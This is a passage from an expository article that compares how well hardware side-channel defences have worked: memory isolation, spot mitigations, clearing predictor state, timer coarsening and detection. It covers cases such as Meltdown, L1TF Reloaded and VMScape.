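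Keeping secrets out of memory that an attack could reach was nearly as effective and took far fewer resources. Separate kernel page tables stopped Meltdown, Amazon's unmapped guest memory stopped L1TF Reloaded from reading other customers' data, and Chrome's site isolation kept the FLOP attack within one site. Engineers had designed all three defences before they knew about the attacks. This is strong evidence for the approach, because a defence built in response to an attack will do well against that attack.

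Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a secret. Several proposals for Linux would hide selected memory from the kernel, but they leave that choice to the user. Hertogh and colleagues found that Amazon also keeps guests' processor registers out of the record where Linux normally saves them. But they note that hypervisors can't easily unmap the buffers they share with guests to move data to and from devices. A secret that passes through such a buffer could still be exposed.

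Some repairs remove a single piece of vulnerable code instead of the secrets it could reach. Hertogh and colleagues include these repairs, among them their own Linux patch, in what they call "spot mitigations", which make a known attack impractical without removing its cause. Operators should install such repairs because they are quick and add almost no overhead, but each fixes only vulnerable code that someone has already found.

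Clearing shared state has a mixed record. It works if the processor clears everything, at the right moment, on every switch between programs, and the cases include a failure of each kind:

- Intel's predictor barrier left some return predictions in place on two recent processor designs, which Wikner used to attack one process from another.
- TONTOU contaminated the predictor again after the kernel had cleaned it.
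- Linux did not clear the predictor between a guest and QEMU until the researchers reported VMScape.

Rüegge and colleagues found that the race condition behind Branch Privilege Injection also had one variant that got past the predictor barrier and another that crossed from a guest to its hypervisor. Clearing the smallest cache had a different problem. It removes data that an earlier program left behind, but an attacker may be able to make the system load more. In 2018, Canella and colleagues described how the original L1TF attack used a feature of SGX, Intel's protected areas of memory, to load chosen data into the cache first. Seven years later, L1TF Reloaded used the hypervisor's own code for the same purpose.

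Clearing is still worth doing because it is often the only option on processors already in use, and it can add little overhead, as the VMScape fix usually does. But a barrier may not cover every case its name suggests.

Slowing the attacker failed wherever it was the main protection. Browser makers made their clocks less precise, but researchers amplified the signal or found other ways to measure it. At Cloudflare, the best known attack became 360 times faster in a few years, and even a clock on a server more than 1,200 km away was still stable enough to use. Google Cloud's undisclosed defence made readings less reliable but did not stop L1TF Reloaded from recovering keys. Slowing can protect large amounts of data, as the table of copying times suggests, but it protects a password much less. It can also give an operator time to install a better fix.

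Detection was the least effective defense. Cloudflare's monitor missed the new attack, and neither Google nor Amazon noticed L1TF Reloaded during several months of testing. Hertogh and colleagues explain that ordinary monitoring tools record programs' visible behavior, while these attacks leave traces in the processor's hidden state. An operator is more likely to notice if someone later uses a stolen credential from an unfamiliar place, because ordinary logs record that.
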